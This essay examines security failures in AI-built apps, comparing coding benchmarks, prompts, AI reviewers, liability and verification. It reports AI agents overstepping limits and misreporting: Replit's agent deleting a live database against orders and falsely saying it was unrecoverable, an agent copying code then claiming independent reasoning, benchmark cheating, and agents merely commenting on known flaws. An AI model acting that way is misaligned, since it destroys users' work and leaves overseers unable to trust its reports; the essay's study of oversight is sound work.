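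### Whose job was it to check?

The platforms and their critics disagree about who should have prevented these failures. After Red Access reported thousands of exposed apps, Lovable told Wired that its product includes the tools to make an app secure, and that configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility". Futurism objected that these companies also claim that creating software is as simple as describing it to an AI. In its view, the resulting code will have flaws that only an experienced developer or security expert could identify.

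Lovable's position is most convincing for choices that depend on what the builder wants. Only the builder knows whether a page of prices is for customers or staff, and she can change the setting if the platform explains it in plain words. The position is much less convincing when an access rule is missing. The physiotherapist can decide that patients should see only their own appointments, but she can't check whether the code enforces her decision.

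Deng and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between responsibility and capability. The AI does most of the design and programming, but many agents leave the user responsible for design quality, security review, publication and maintenance. The team attributed 72 of the flaws in its audit to security steps the AI left to the user, and rated two-thirds of those 72 as high or critical in severity.

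In one of these cases, the AI wrote code that exported the app's database to backup files, and left it to the user to exclude those files when sharing the project's code. An experienced developer would do this routinely, but this user published the files on GitHub, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The user made the mistake, but probably didn't know to exclude the files.

Builders bear some responsibility. A person who cannot judge a piece of work can still decide not to use it for something important, or can pay somebody to check it. The non-developers in the survey tended to agree that AI code is good enough for demos but not for real use. Anyone who believes that has some reason to hesitate before storing patients' records in a vibe-coded app, even if she cannot name anything that might be wrong with it.

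But her suspicion is too general for her to identify which apps are dangerous, and the platform encourages her to publish. Her patients are even worse off, because they never agreed to take the risk and have no way of knowing that nobody checked the app.

Deng and colleagues would move part of the duty to the developers of AI agents, who can carry it out. They propose that an agent automatically confirm, before an app is published, that secret files are excluded and default passwords have been replaced. If the agent notices an unresolved security risk, it should stop the release instead of leaving a comment in the code.

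Their advice to users is harder to follow. It includes giving the AI explicit security instructions and, before publishing, asking it to check how the app handles sign-in, permissions and secrets. A novice can't judge whether the AI has done these things. The one recommendation that needs no expertise is to treat these apps as prototypes and not casually expose them to real users. That would limit the clinic to a calendar with no patient accounts, and it would rule out many of the HR platforms, customer databases and online shops that people now build this way.

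## Can a better model, a better prompt or a second AI replace the builder's judgement?

The physiotherapist can't judge whether her app's access rules are sound, but she may not need to. A newer model might get the rules right, a better-worded prompt might make the AI more careful, or a second AI could check the first one's work. All three are easy to try, and none requires her to read code.

### Better models

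AI models have become much better at building apps that work. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) gives a model a non-technical description of a web app, less than a page long, and up to five hours to build it. An AI agent then clicks through 20 to 60 tests of the finished app. Each test is a series of steps, such as signing in and creating a record, and the app passes the test if at least 90% of the steps succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 20.09%. On 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 93.77%, taking about 40 minutes and costing about $22 per app.

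These apps resemble the clinic's, since many have user accounts and the models can use Supabase for sign-in and storage. But the benchmark tests only what a builder could test herself. The published method doesn't mention trying to fetch another user's data or send a request that the app's buttons don't offer. Vals AI lets visitors try some of the apps, but asks them not to enter sensitive personal data because it can't guarantee security.

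Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, does test security, using a leaderboard that extends SusVibes, the benchmark in which agents rebuild features that human developers first wrote insecurely. In June 2026, the best entry for security on its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* produced working features in 84.9% of tasks, but working features that were also secure in only 24.0%. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% and 37.4% by September.

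The table below combines the two benchmarks. The first column of scores comes from Vals AI and the next two from Haynes. The last column is the second score minus the third.

| Model | Vibe Code Bench | Endor Labs: works | Endor Labs: works and is secure | Endor Labs: works but is insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.26% | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.59% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
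| Claude Opus 5 | 88.40% | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.50% | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.35% | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% |

The newer models are clearly better at security. Fable 5.1 produced almost twice as many secure features as Fable 5, and Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 14 percentage points. However, the last column rose from 40.7% to 49.8% for Fable and barely changed for OpenAI's models. The newer models turned some failures into secure features and others into features that work but have a flaw. A builder can discard a feature that fails, but she will publish a flawed one if it works. On tasks like these, upgrading would give her more features that are secure but wouldn't reduce the number with hidden flaws.

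The two versions of Fable also have almost the same score on Vibe Code Bench. If the physiotherapist compared them by clicking through apps each had built, she would have no reason to prefer the safer version.

Haynes points out that about 42% of the working features were secure for both Fable 5.1 and Astra. Two similar numbers are weak evidence for his suggestion that this reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness in one model. Opus 5, an earlier model, had already reached 43.9%, and the three models are too close to rank. Plate (2026) notes in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* that differences of two or three points can be random. Endor Labs' own posts give slightly different security scores for Fable 5.1, since Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, puts it at 36.9%, a difference of about one task.

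The software around the model also affects security. Fable 5 scored 19.6% for security in Anthropic's Claude Code, but Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) reports 29% for the same model in Cursor, another coding tool. So a builder who knows only which model a platform uses can tell little about how secure its code will be.

Some of the secure solutions show that a model can work out a rule nobody gave it, which is the kind of judgement the physiotherapist lacks. In one task, an agent had to rebuild the part of Home Assistant, a program for controlling home devices, that displays its error log. The original developers had served the log in a way that skipped the sign-in check, so anyone on the network could read it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes how Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code, noticed that files served this way bypass the check, and wrote a version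 that requires sign-in. It took 3.3 minutes and cost $1.66, and no other combination on the leaderboard had solved the task securely.

Endor Labs tries to exclude solutions that a model reproduced from its training data or copied from elsewhere. Counting them would raise Fable 5.1's security score from 37.4% to 41.3% and Opus 5's from 32.4% to 46.4%. The lower scores are probably a better guide for a new app, because a new app has no published fix for the model to reproduce.

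Veracode, another security company, reports less progress. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average pass rate on the company's security tests at 56% and calls progress stalled. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the best of 11 new models, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, below the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini the previous October.

These results are compatible with Endor Labs' because the tests differ. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) explains that a model completes a single function from a comment describing what it should do, and the company's scanner then looks for four kinds of flaw. GPT-5.5 was also Endor Labs' leader in June, before newer models made large gains, so Veracode's summer figures don't rule out a later improvement.

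The percentages are also not comparable, because they come from different tasks. The 94% is for building apps, the 37% is for rebuilding features with a history of flaws, and the 56% is for completing short functions. None of the three benchmarks includes attacks on a complete app that a model built from a novice's description, which is the test most relevant to the clinic.

### Better prompts

Deng and colleagues tested whether prompts could keep an AI from repeating its mistakes. From their audit, they randomly chose 70 flaws whose circumstances they could reconstruct. For each one, they either restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared or removed only the flawed code, then asked an agent for the same functionality again. They checked by hand whether the flaw had come back.

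The baseline used GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, and a short request like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing, and no request mentioned the flaw. The experiment covered 70 flaws under eight conditions, with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 1,680 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) | Share | Change in percentage points |
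| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% | |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% | −14.8 |
| Added a ready-made set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% | −13.8 |
| Asked for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% | −2.9 |
| Asked the agent to "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% | −1.9 |
| Used the strongest model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 | 26.2% | +0.5 |
| Used the weakest model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 | 39.5% | +13.8 |
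| Gave detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% | +20.0 |

The best result came from adding the phrase "ready for production" to the prompt, which anyone can do. The phrase reduced six of the seven kinds of flaw in the experiment. Violations of hidden security rules, the most common kind in the audit, recurred in 24.2% of baseline runs but only 6.1% of runs with the phrase. Deng and colleagues suggest that it works because it makes robustness part of what counts as finished.

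Asking the agent to review its changes prevented the flaw in only four more runs than the baseline. That difference could easily be chance, because in 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and condition, some repeated attempts were secure and others weren't. The instruction was also general and came with the original request, so a separate review focused on security might work better.

The detailed technical instructions made things much worse. After reading the agents' logs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents followed detailed instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. The researchers advise users not to include technical details they don't fully understand. So the physiotherapist could harm her app by copying a professional-looking prompt from the internet. The study's instructions left out the security requirement, which an expert might have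 included, so the result doesn't show that experts write bad prompts.

The strongest of the three models in this experiment did no better than the middle one. This doesn't conflict with Endor Labs' results, because all three models came from one generation, whereas the largest gains on Endor Labs' leaderboard came from newer generations. The experiment shows that paying for the largest model may not help, but it doesn't rule out improvement in future models.

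Even the best prompt leaves a lot of risk, because an app has many places where something can go wrong. If the AI introduces a flaw at each of n places with probability p, independently, then

probability that the app has none of these flaws = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The flawed apps in the audit had a median of six flaws. If an app has six places where the AI could introduce a flaw, and it does so at the baseline rate of 25.7%, the app has only a 17% chance of having none. With the "ready for production" prompt, the chance is about 50%. For a 95% chance, the AI would have to get each place wrong less than 1% of the time. This calculation is rough because mistakes in one app are probably related and the prompts might have different effects on another model.

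Deng and colleagues also checked only whether the flaw came back, not whether the new feature worked. A prompt could therefore look safe partly because it made the agent build less.

In the SusVibes experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet three levels of help with security. The first was the general reminder used in the main tests. For the second, the agent chose the relevant types of weakness from a list before it started coding. For the third, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task involved.

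| Help with security | Working features (of 186) | Working and secure | Secure share of working features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 21% |
| Agent chooses the risks itself | 93 | 27 | 29% |
| Researchers name the risk | 103 | 28 | 27% |

Telling the agent the exact type of risk produced only six more secure features. The agent could presumably have written many of the missing protections, but knowing the type of weakness doesn't show where it occurs in a large project. Fewer features worked when the agent focused more on security, especially when it chose the risks itself. These results come from a 2025 model, so a newer one might make better use of the same help.

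The physiotherapist would see only the second column. If she tried the prompts on many features, she would notice that asking the agent to think about risks broke more of them, but not that the working ones were safer. So she would go back to the simpler prompt.

### The AI's account of its own work

An AI agent may recognise a risk and still submit the flawed code. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the flaw came back in 434 runs, and in 90 of these (20.7%) the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk in its log. In those 90 runs, it often added a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem.

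If the AI warns the physiotherapist in the chat that strangers may be able to read the appointments, she can ask it to fix this before she publishes. A warning in a code comment doesn't help her because she doesn't read the code. The researchers found no explicit acknowledgement in the other 344 runs, so she can't take silence as a sign that the app is safe.

An AI can also give a false account of what it has done. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, wrote that Replit's agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building on Replit, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

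Lemkin also posted messages in which the agent said it had panicked. These messages are poor evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model writes such explanations afterwards and they may not reflect the actual cause. Lemkin was also in an easier position than the physiotherapist. He could see that his data was gone, and he could try restoring it to test the claim that it was lost. If the AI tells the physiotherapist that patients can see only their own appointments, she doesn't know how to test that.

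In a 2026 case, an AI agent gave a plausible but false account of its own work. Endor Labs asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to rebuild part of Mako, a tool for generating web pages, and told it not to recover an existing solution. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, found that the agent had located an installed copy of Mako inside the project's folder and copied the missing code character for character, including a comment. The agent then wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", but its log contained no earlier draft or idea that the copy could have confirmed.

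Copying from an installed package might be harmless in ordinary work, and the copied code was a correct solution. The false explanation is more worrying, because a person who read only the agent's message would think the agent had worked out the solution and then found support for it, and would have more reason to trust the code. Compagna discovered the truth by comparing the message with a technical log that a novice would struggle to follow.

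This one case doesn't show how often agents misdescribe their work. The same review confirmed 182 cases of cheating across the leaderboard, but an agent can cheat on a benchmark without giving a false account of what it did. In 137 of the cases, the model had reproduced a solution from its training data. Some models may also behave better than others, since Compagna found no confirmed cheating by Astra. He partly credits Codex, the OpenAI software that ran it, which confines the agent to one folder and a list of approved commands.

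### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer can find many flaws if people set it up well. Deng and colleagues relied on such reviewers to audit 200 apps, so their records show both what the reviewers found and how often they were wrong. The reviewers audited each app four times. On average, an audit took about ten minutes and produced 14 reports.

After the team merged and filtered the results, about 11 possible flaws per app remained. An attacker could exploit about six of them, and the other 44% were false alarms by that standard.

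An AI checked the reports against the live apps, which removed most of the false alarms. It rejected 838 possible flaws and kept 1,287. The human reviewers later rejected only 101 of those it kept, so about 92% were real. An AI that tests possible flaws is evidently much more reliable than one that only lists them.

It is harder to know what the reviewers missed. The independent check of 20 projects found no missed flaws, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The results also combine all four audits, so they don't show how well a single audit would do. A platform's free scan, which the physiotherapist can run with a click, may be much less thorough.

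Results elsewhere are less impressive. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* tests AI agents on security tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score. It succeeded on 49.4% of the tasks about vulnerabilities in code and 84.2% of those about the security of APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange requests). Newer models may do better.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how well an agent could predict which types of weakness applied to its own task. On average it chose 7.2 types when only about one applied. Roughly nine in ten of its choices were wrong, and it missed about a third of the relevant types even in its most successful group of solutions. The agent made these predictions before coding rather than by reviewing finished code, but a list this inaccurate would be of little use to a builder.

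Using two AI reviewers helps most if they miss different flaws. Suppose each misses a share m of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If each reviewer misses 30% of flaws, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0) together miss 9%. If their mistakes are moderately related (ρ = 0.5), they miss 19.5%, and if they always miss the same flaws (ρ = 1), the second reviewer adds nothing.

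It's unclear how often an AI reviewer misses the same flaws as the AI that wrote the code. Models seem to have different strengths when they write code. Zhao and colleagues found that Kimi K2 was better at avoiding encryption mistakes, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was better at access control. That suggests a reviewer from a different company could catch some of what the first AI missed, though writing secure code and finding flaws are different skills. But models learn from much of the same public code, so they probably miss some of the same flaws.

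Test results can be wrong too. Compagna reviewed Endor Labs' findings and found that the scoring program had marked a feature for Pillow, an image-handling tool, as secure even though the feature had failed the only security test. The program had counted the failed tests without checking which ones they were. Compagna understood the tests and noticed the error, which a builder who saw only the final result would have missed.

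### What can a builder do with the reviewer's report?

Suppose the physiotherapist's reviewer reports 11 problems, of which six are real, as in an average app from the audit. She can't tell which six, so the sensible choice is to ask her AI to fix all 11. That would work well if every fix succeeded and unnecessary fixes did no harm.

But an unnecessary fix can break a feature. The AI might respond to a false alarm about the public calendar by hiding it from everyone who hasn't signed in. The builder would notice and complain, and the AI could then make more than the calendar public. An expert would reject the false alarm at the start.

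SRLabs, a security consultancy, points out that finding a flaw in open-source software reduces risk only after the maintainers accept the report, somebody fixes the code, and users install the new version. The maintainers can judge whether a report is right and whether the fix is good, but the physiotherapist has to make the same decisions about her app without being able to judge either.

Experts can make these decisions, but their time is expensive. Haynes calculates that Fable 5.1's run on the leaderboard cost $672 and produced 156 working features, 67 of them secure. Someone would have to examine all 156 to find the secure ones, which would cost $7,800 at half an hour each and $100 an hour. This assumes that a person reviews every feature. An AI reviewer might do some of that work, but cheaper AI work doesn't make human review cheaper.

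A clean report is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an app has six flaws and the reviewer misses 30% of flaws, always the same ones. The chance that the first review misses all six is less than 0.1%. The physiotherapist has the AI fix whatever the review finds, then runs it again. If every fix is perfect, the second report will be clean, because any flaws that remain are ones this reviewer always misses. The chance that the app is now free of flaws is only 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

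A second reviewer would raise that chance to about 57% if its blind spots were unrelated to the first reviewer's, or to about 27% if their mistakes were moderately related. These figures are invented except for the six flaws, but they illustrate why she should prefer a different reviewer to another scan with the same one. Repairing an app until its reviewer has no complaints can also repeat the problem with repairing it until it works, because both leave the flaws that the check doesn't cover.

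The most useful report for her would include a demonstration. The AI that tested suspected flaws for Deng and colleagues sent requests to the live apps, and a reviewer for builders could do the same and show her the result. "The appointments table lacks a row-level security policy" means little to her, but she would understand a link that shows the clinic's appointments in a browser where she isn't signed in. After the repair, she could open the link again to check that the appointments no longer appear, while her patients check that they can still see their own.

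She should open the link herself rather than rely on a screenshot, because the AI may have legitimate access to the database, and a list of real patients' names wouldn't prove that a stranger could get it. She would also need to tell a proper repair from one that blocks only that link. The reviewer could help by trying several variations of the request, although she would then be trusting it to choose good ones.

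Some flaws are difficult to demonstrate this way. A builder may not recognise an outdated method of scrambling passwords as a problem, and she can't see the difference of a few milliseconds in response time that reveals which usernames exist. A demonstration also can't reveal a flaw that the reviewer missed. For those flaws, she needs to know how often the reviewer misses flaws in apps like hers, and only someone who can find them can measure that.

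## How do people rely on work they cannot check, and would it help here?

The physiotherapist's own patients can't judge her work. A man whose knee improves after six sessions doesn't know whether two would have been enough, or whether the knee would have healed without her. He can still reasonably rely on her because she had to pass examinations, colleagues can report her if she is incompetent, and he can claim damages if she injures him. Clients rely on lawyers, and managers on accountants, in much the same way. In each case somebody else can judge the work, but there may be no such person when the physiotherapist publishes her booking app.

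### Buying what one cannot judge

A credence good is a good whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Economists had already distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, which people can judge only after trying them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after a repair is done and the bill paid.

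*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists software among its main examples, along with car repairs and medical treatment. In the clinic's app, the calendar is an experience good and the access rules are a credence good.

When buyers cannot judge quality, good work can also disappear from a market. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers get only lemons, and the price falls to $1,000.

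Software buyers could produce a similar result. If two people sell booking apps to clinics and only one pays for a security review, clinics see two similar calendars and choose the cheaper one. But the comparison with used cars is imperfect, because a dealer knows which cars are lemons, while the physiotherapist doesn't know whether her app leaks data. Making every seller honest would therefore fix the car market but leave most of these apps as they are, because their builders don't know of any flaws to disclose.

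### What makes the reliance reasonable?

Dulleck and colleagues tested several safeguards in an experiment with 936 participants. Customers knew they had either a small or a large problem, but not which. A seller set prices for a cheap and an expensive treatment. If a customer accepted, the seller learned which problem the customer had, chose a treatment and charged the customer. The cheap treatment did nothing for a large problem. The table shows the results with no safeguard and with each safeguard on its own. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

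| Safeguard | Customers who bought | Customers with a large problem who got the cheap treatment | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Customers can see which treatment they got | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Customers can recognise a seller they have dealt with before | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Customers can choose between sellers | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Sellers must solve the problem (liability) | 82% | Not possible | 84% |

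Only liability made a large difference. Letting customers see which treatment they got hardly helped, because they still didn't know which one they needed. Lovable gives the physiotherapist similar information when it lets her inspect her app's code.

The experiment makes liability look more effective than it is, because its rules made it impossible for a liable seller to give too little. A real court acts only after the harm, and only if somebody notices it and can prove the cause. Reputation also worked more easily in the experiment than it would with apps, because customers who received the wrong treatment found out at once. Only 32% of them bought again in the next round, compared with 57% of those who had been served well. The physiotherapist's patients wouldn't find out that a stranger had read their records.

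Anderson illustrates the effect of liability with disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the example fits Anderson's claim that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer from its failure.

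Whether liability would change a builder's behavior depends on why she skipped the check. In the earlier invented example of a $500 review, making a builder liable for the whole loss raises the review's value to her from $320 to $8,000. But a builder who underestimates the risk would still value it at only $200. A platform is better placed to respond, because it can learn how often its apps leak and change them all at once.

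In an independent audit, the buyer relies on an expert's judgement instead of their own, so it matters who pays the expert. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure products. Under the American government's Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory, so it had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson worked on half a dozen or so disputed cases under the later scheme and says it proved satisfactory in none of them, though disputed cases are presumably worse than average. The same concern applies when a platform that wants its users to publish their apps also scans those apps for security problems.

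Having human experts audit every new Lovable app would also take about 3,400 full-time reviewers, if each audit took one hour and builders put 135,000 new apps online each week, which is a rough and probably high estimate. Reviewing only the apps that hold personal records would take fewer.

Licensing avoids repeated audits by examining the expert once. This works for doctors because a doctor who passes will still have most of the same skills next year. AI models change every few months, and the same model can get quite different security scores in different coding tools. A licence for a coding AI would have to cover a particular combination of model and tool, and expire when either changed. Licensing the builders instead would exclude most of the people the platforms are meant for.

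Reputation also fails as a guide to security. Willison no longer treats good tests and documentation as signs of quality, since an AI can produce both in bulk. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks. Such use is reasonable evidence that the features work, but it reveals little about access control.

### When the expert is an AI

Some economists have begun to study AI advice as a credence good. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran markets much like those of Dulleck and colleagues, but with language models as the experts. In markets without liability where the customers were also AI, no customer bought. The experts set aggressive prices and consistently intended to cheat, and the customers distrusted them. Markets with human customers and AI experts were generally less efficient than all-human markets.

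Results were much better when human experts could delegate to an AI, choose its objective and have that objective shown to customers. Many chose an AI that aimed for the greatest total benefit, and customers preferred these experts to the self-interested ones. Efficiency was then very high even without liability. The gain disappeared when the objectives were hidden.

Disclosure might therefore help when people worry that an AI serves somebody else's interests. For example, a platform could disclose whether its AI aims mainly to get apps published quickly. But the experts in Erlei's markets could diagnose every problem perfectly and at no cost, so the only question was whether they would use that knowledge honestly. An AI can also make mistakes, so even one that is trying to protect patients' records can write the access check the wrong way round.

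A customer could also send an AI to deal with the expert. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) has GPT-5.1 play both customer and expert. It notes that such models have far more expert knowledge than a human customer would, but says how well they cope with these markets is an open question.

### Finding a layer one can verify

Managers can also supervise work they don't understand by checking the parts or results that they can verify. Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, recommends this approach to programmers in his talk *Vibe coding in prod*. A technology chief can write acceptance tests for a specialist's work, a product manager can try the product, and a chief executive can spot-check an accountant's key figures.

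Schluntz says he used this approach to add 22,000 lines written by Claude to the software Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. He advises keeping vibe coding to "leaf nodes", parts of a program that nothing else depends on, so that a mistake can't spread. He makes an exception for technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to change later) because he knows no way to detect it without reading the code.

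His exception shows that the argument holds only if there is a verifiable layer for the property that matters and the person in charge can use it. The chief executive's spot checks work because the accountant's mistakes would appear among figures she can look up. If 5% of the entries are wrong, checking 50 at random will reveal at least one mistake about 92% of the time. But if the physiotherapist tries 50 of her app's screens, she won't find an open database, because no screen shows it.

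Unlike technical debt, access control has a verifiable layer, because someone can test it by sending requests. So the argument holds for the clinic's app, but only for a person who knows which requests to send. The advice about leaf nodes could even mislead her. No other software depends on the booking app, so all of it might count as a leaf, but her patients' privacy depends on it.

### Professionals who ship code nobody reads

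Some professional teams now work entirely at this layer. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how StrongDM, a security software company, builds programs under rules that humans must not write or review code. Agents work from specifications and "scenarios" and keep revising the code until it behaves as the scenarios require.

A scenario describes something a user does from beginning to end. StrongDM, quoted in jmason.ie (2026), says its team often stores scenarios outside the project's code, like a "holdout" set in machine learning, which researchers keep out of training so they can test a model on unfamiliar examples. Hiding the scenarios makes it much harder for an agent to write code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The team also built replicas of outside services such as Slack, which StrongDM calls a Digital Twin Universe, so that agents can test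 their work with them.

It is less clear how much of the checking people design. StrongDM says humans define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. But Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* says no human wrote the test that validated the code or built the replicas. Both could be true if people choose the scenarios and agents turn them into tests. The article adds that existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that somebody looked at the work, so responsibility is hard to trace when nobody did.

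Most of this evidence comes from the company itself. Willison saw a demonstration, which shows that the system exists and does something useful but does not replace a security audit. A blogger at jmason.ie found the scenarios interesting but wondered how much poor code would result, especially in a security product.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room for improvement. Stanford Law School puts the team at three engineers, so that guideline implies about $750,000 over 250 working days. The three engineers also know what attackers do. If the physiotherapist wrote the scenarios, she would probably describe patients booking appointments and leave out the stranger, and hiding the scenarios from the AI wouldn't fix that omission.

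### Defaults that refuse

A platform can make some of these decisions in advance. Under a closed default, nobody can read anything until a rule allows it. If someone forgets a rule, the calendar is blank, so the physiotherapist notices and complains.

The default must also stay in place when she complains, since the AI can respond by opening the table to everyone. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) report a similar episode at the consultancy Thoughtworks, where they were preparing a colleague's vibe-coded video tool for wider use. The AI recommended making the tool's file storage public. When they questioned this, it replied that every company does it, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused.

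Koul and colleagues conclude that instructions to the AI are not enough. They propose templates with sign-in and private storage already set up, along with automatic checks that block publication if the code breaks a rule. These checks have to run outside the AI's control, because otherwise it could argue its way past them or switch them off. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement instead.

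Xie's *VibeGuard* (2026) is a check of this kind for software packages. It blocks publication if it finds problems such as exposed passwords or files that should have stayed private, without the developer having to read any code. In a test on eight small projects built for the test, it blocked the seven with planted flaws and passed the clean one. Xie warns that real projects will contain subtler problems. None of the five categories of problem it checks for covers access control, so it could pass an app that shows every record to strangers.

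Templates can also put the access rules in one small place. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from his assumptions.) He notes that one solution is to make the security-critical part small enough that people can find all its bugs. A page of access rules might be that small, even if the rest of the app is not.

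### Proofs, and who reads the specification

Machine-checked proof goes further than any test. Somebody writes down the required property in a formal language, and a person or an AI then writes a proof that the program has it. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author of the proof. For an app that stores students' records, the property might be:

for every request r and record d, returns(r, d) ⇒ signedIn(r) and mayRead(user(r), d).

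The claim to prove is that the app returns a record only to a signed-in user who is allowed to read it. A valid proof covers every possible request, including requests that nobody thought to test. If the code can return a record to anyone else, no valid proof exists.

Somebody still has to check the specification for errors and omissions. If the AI misunderstands the request and writes "not signedIn(r)" in both the program and the property, the checker will accept a proof that only people who aren't signed in can read the records. The property above also doesn't cover changing or deleting records, and an app that never returns anything would satisfy it. The specification may be a few lines long instead of thousands, but the physiotherapist can't read formal notation. If the AI translates it into English for her, she has to trust the translation.

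She could judge examples, though. Software could work out what the specification implies and show her questions such as "Anna has not signed in and asks for Ben's appointment. The app will show it. Is that right?" She would catch the reversed rule immediately, but she would still depend on the software to choose examples that expose the mistakes.

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the program. For example, a flaw in Lovable let other users read a project's source code. That would have exposed any passwords stored there, even if someone had proved the app's own access rules correct.

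### Would any of this have caught the inverted check?

The education app's access check was reversed, so it blocked signed-in users and let everyone else in. This flaw is a useful test of these arrangements because it was serious and simple, and the people who relied on the app could not see it. The answers below are judgements, since nobody has tried these arrangements on that app.

| Arrangement | Would it have caught the flaw? | Who or what would have caught it? | Cost | Would a lone builder have used it? |
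| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for builders | Perhaps, if the training covered tests as a stranger | The builder | Months of study | Probably not by choice |
| Independent audit | Very likely | The auditor | About $100 for an hour | Only if she suspected a problem |
| Liability | Only if it led somebody to order a check | Whoever did that check | The check, or the damages | It would apply to her anyway, but she might not know |
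| Reputation | No | An outsider, after publication | Nothing | Yes |
| Hidden scenarios | Yes, if one involved a stranger | The test software | Little for one scenario, a great deal for StrongDM's whole method | Probably not |
| Closed default | Only if it formed a second barrier | The database | Almost nothing | Yes, if the platform set it |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if the specification was right | The proof checker | A specialist's time | No |

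Reputation made the problem worse here. Lovable had featured the app, so the app's popularity gave users a reason to trust it and exposed more of them to the flaw.

The closed default is harder to judge because the reports don't say where the faulty check was. If it was in the database rule, the default would have made no difference, since the rule explicitly let strangers in. If it was in the server code, a separate database rule might have blocked the strangers the server let through. But server code often uses a secret key that bypasses such rules, and then the database rule wouldn't have stopped them either.

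The platform could most easily have caught the flaw by sending each app the same requests twice before publication, once with a test user's sign-in and once without. This would take seconds of computer time, and the builder wouldn't have to know about the test. Software can't always determine whether a record is public by mistake, but the platform could show the builder some of the records and ask a question she can answer without technical knowledge: "Anyone on the internet can read these students' names and email addresses. Do you want that?"

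That test would miss an app that lets one signed-in student read another's grades, unless the platform also created two student accounts and tried to fetch each one's records from the other. It would also miss badly scrambled passwords and leaks through response times. Platforms also have reason to hesitate, because every warning delays publication and most of the harm from a leak currently falls on the students.

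## What do these failures tell us about overseeing more capable AI?

A platform can test its apps for open databases because someone who works there knows what an open database is and which request would reveal it. The physiotherapist doesn't need that knowledge if she can rely on someone who has it. But several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms human experts at most intellectual work. If they succeed, it may produce some work that nobody can judge, and everyone who relies on that work will be as unable to check it as she is, with no expert to turn to.

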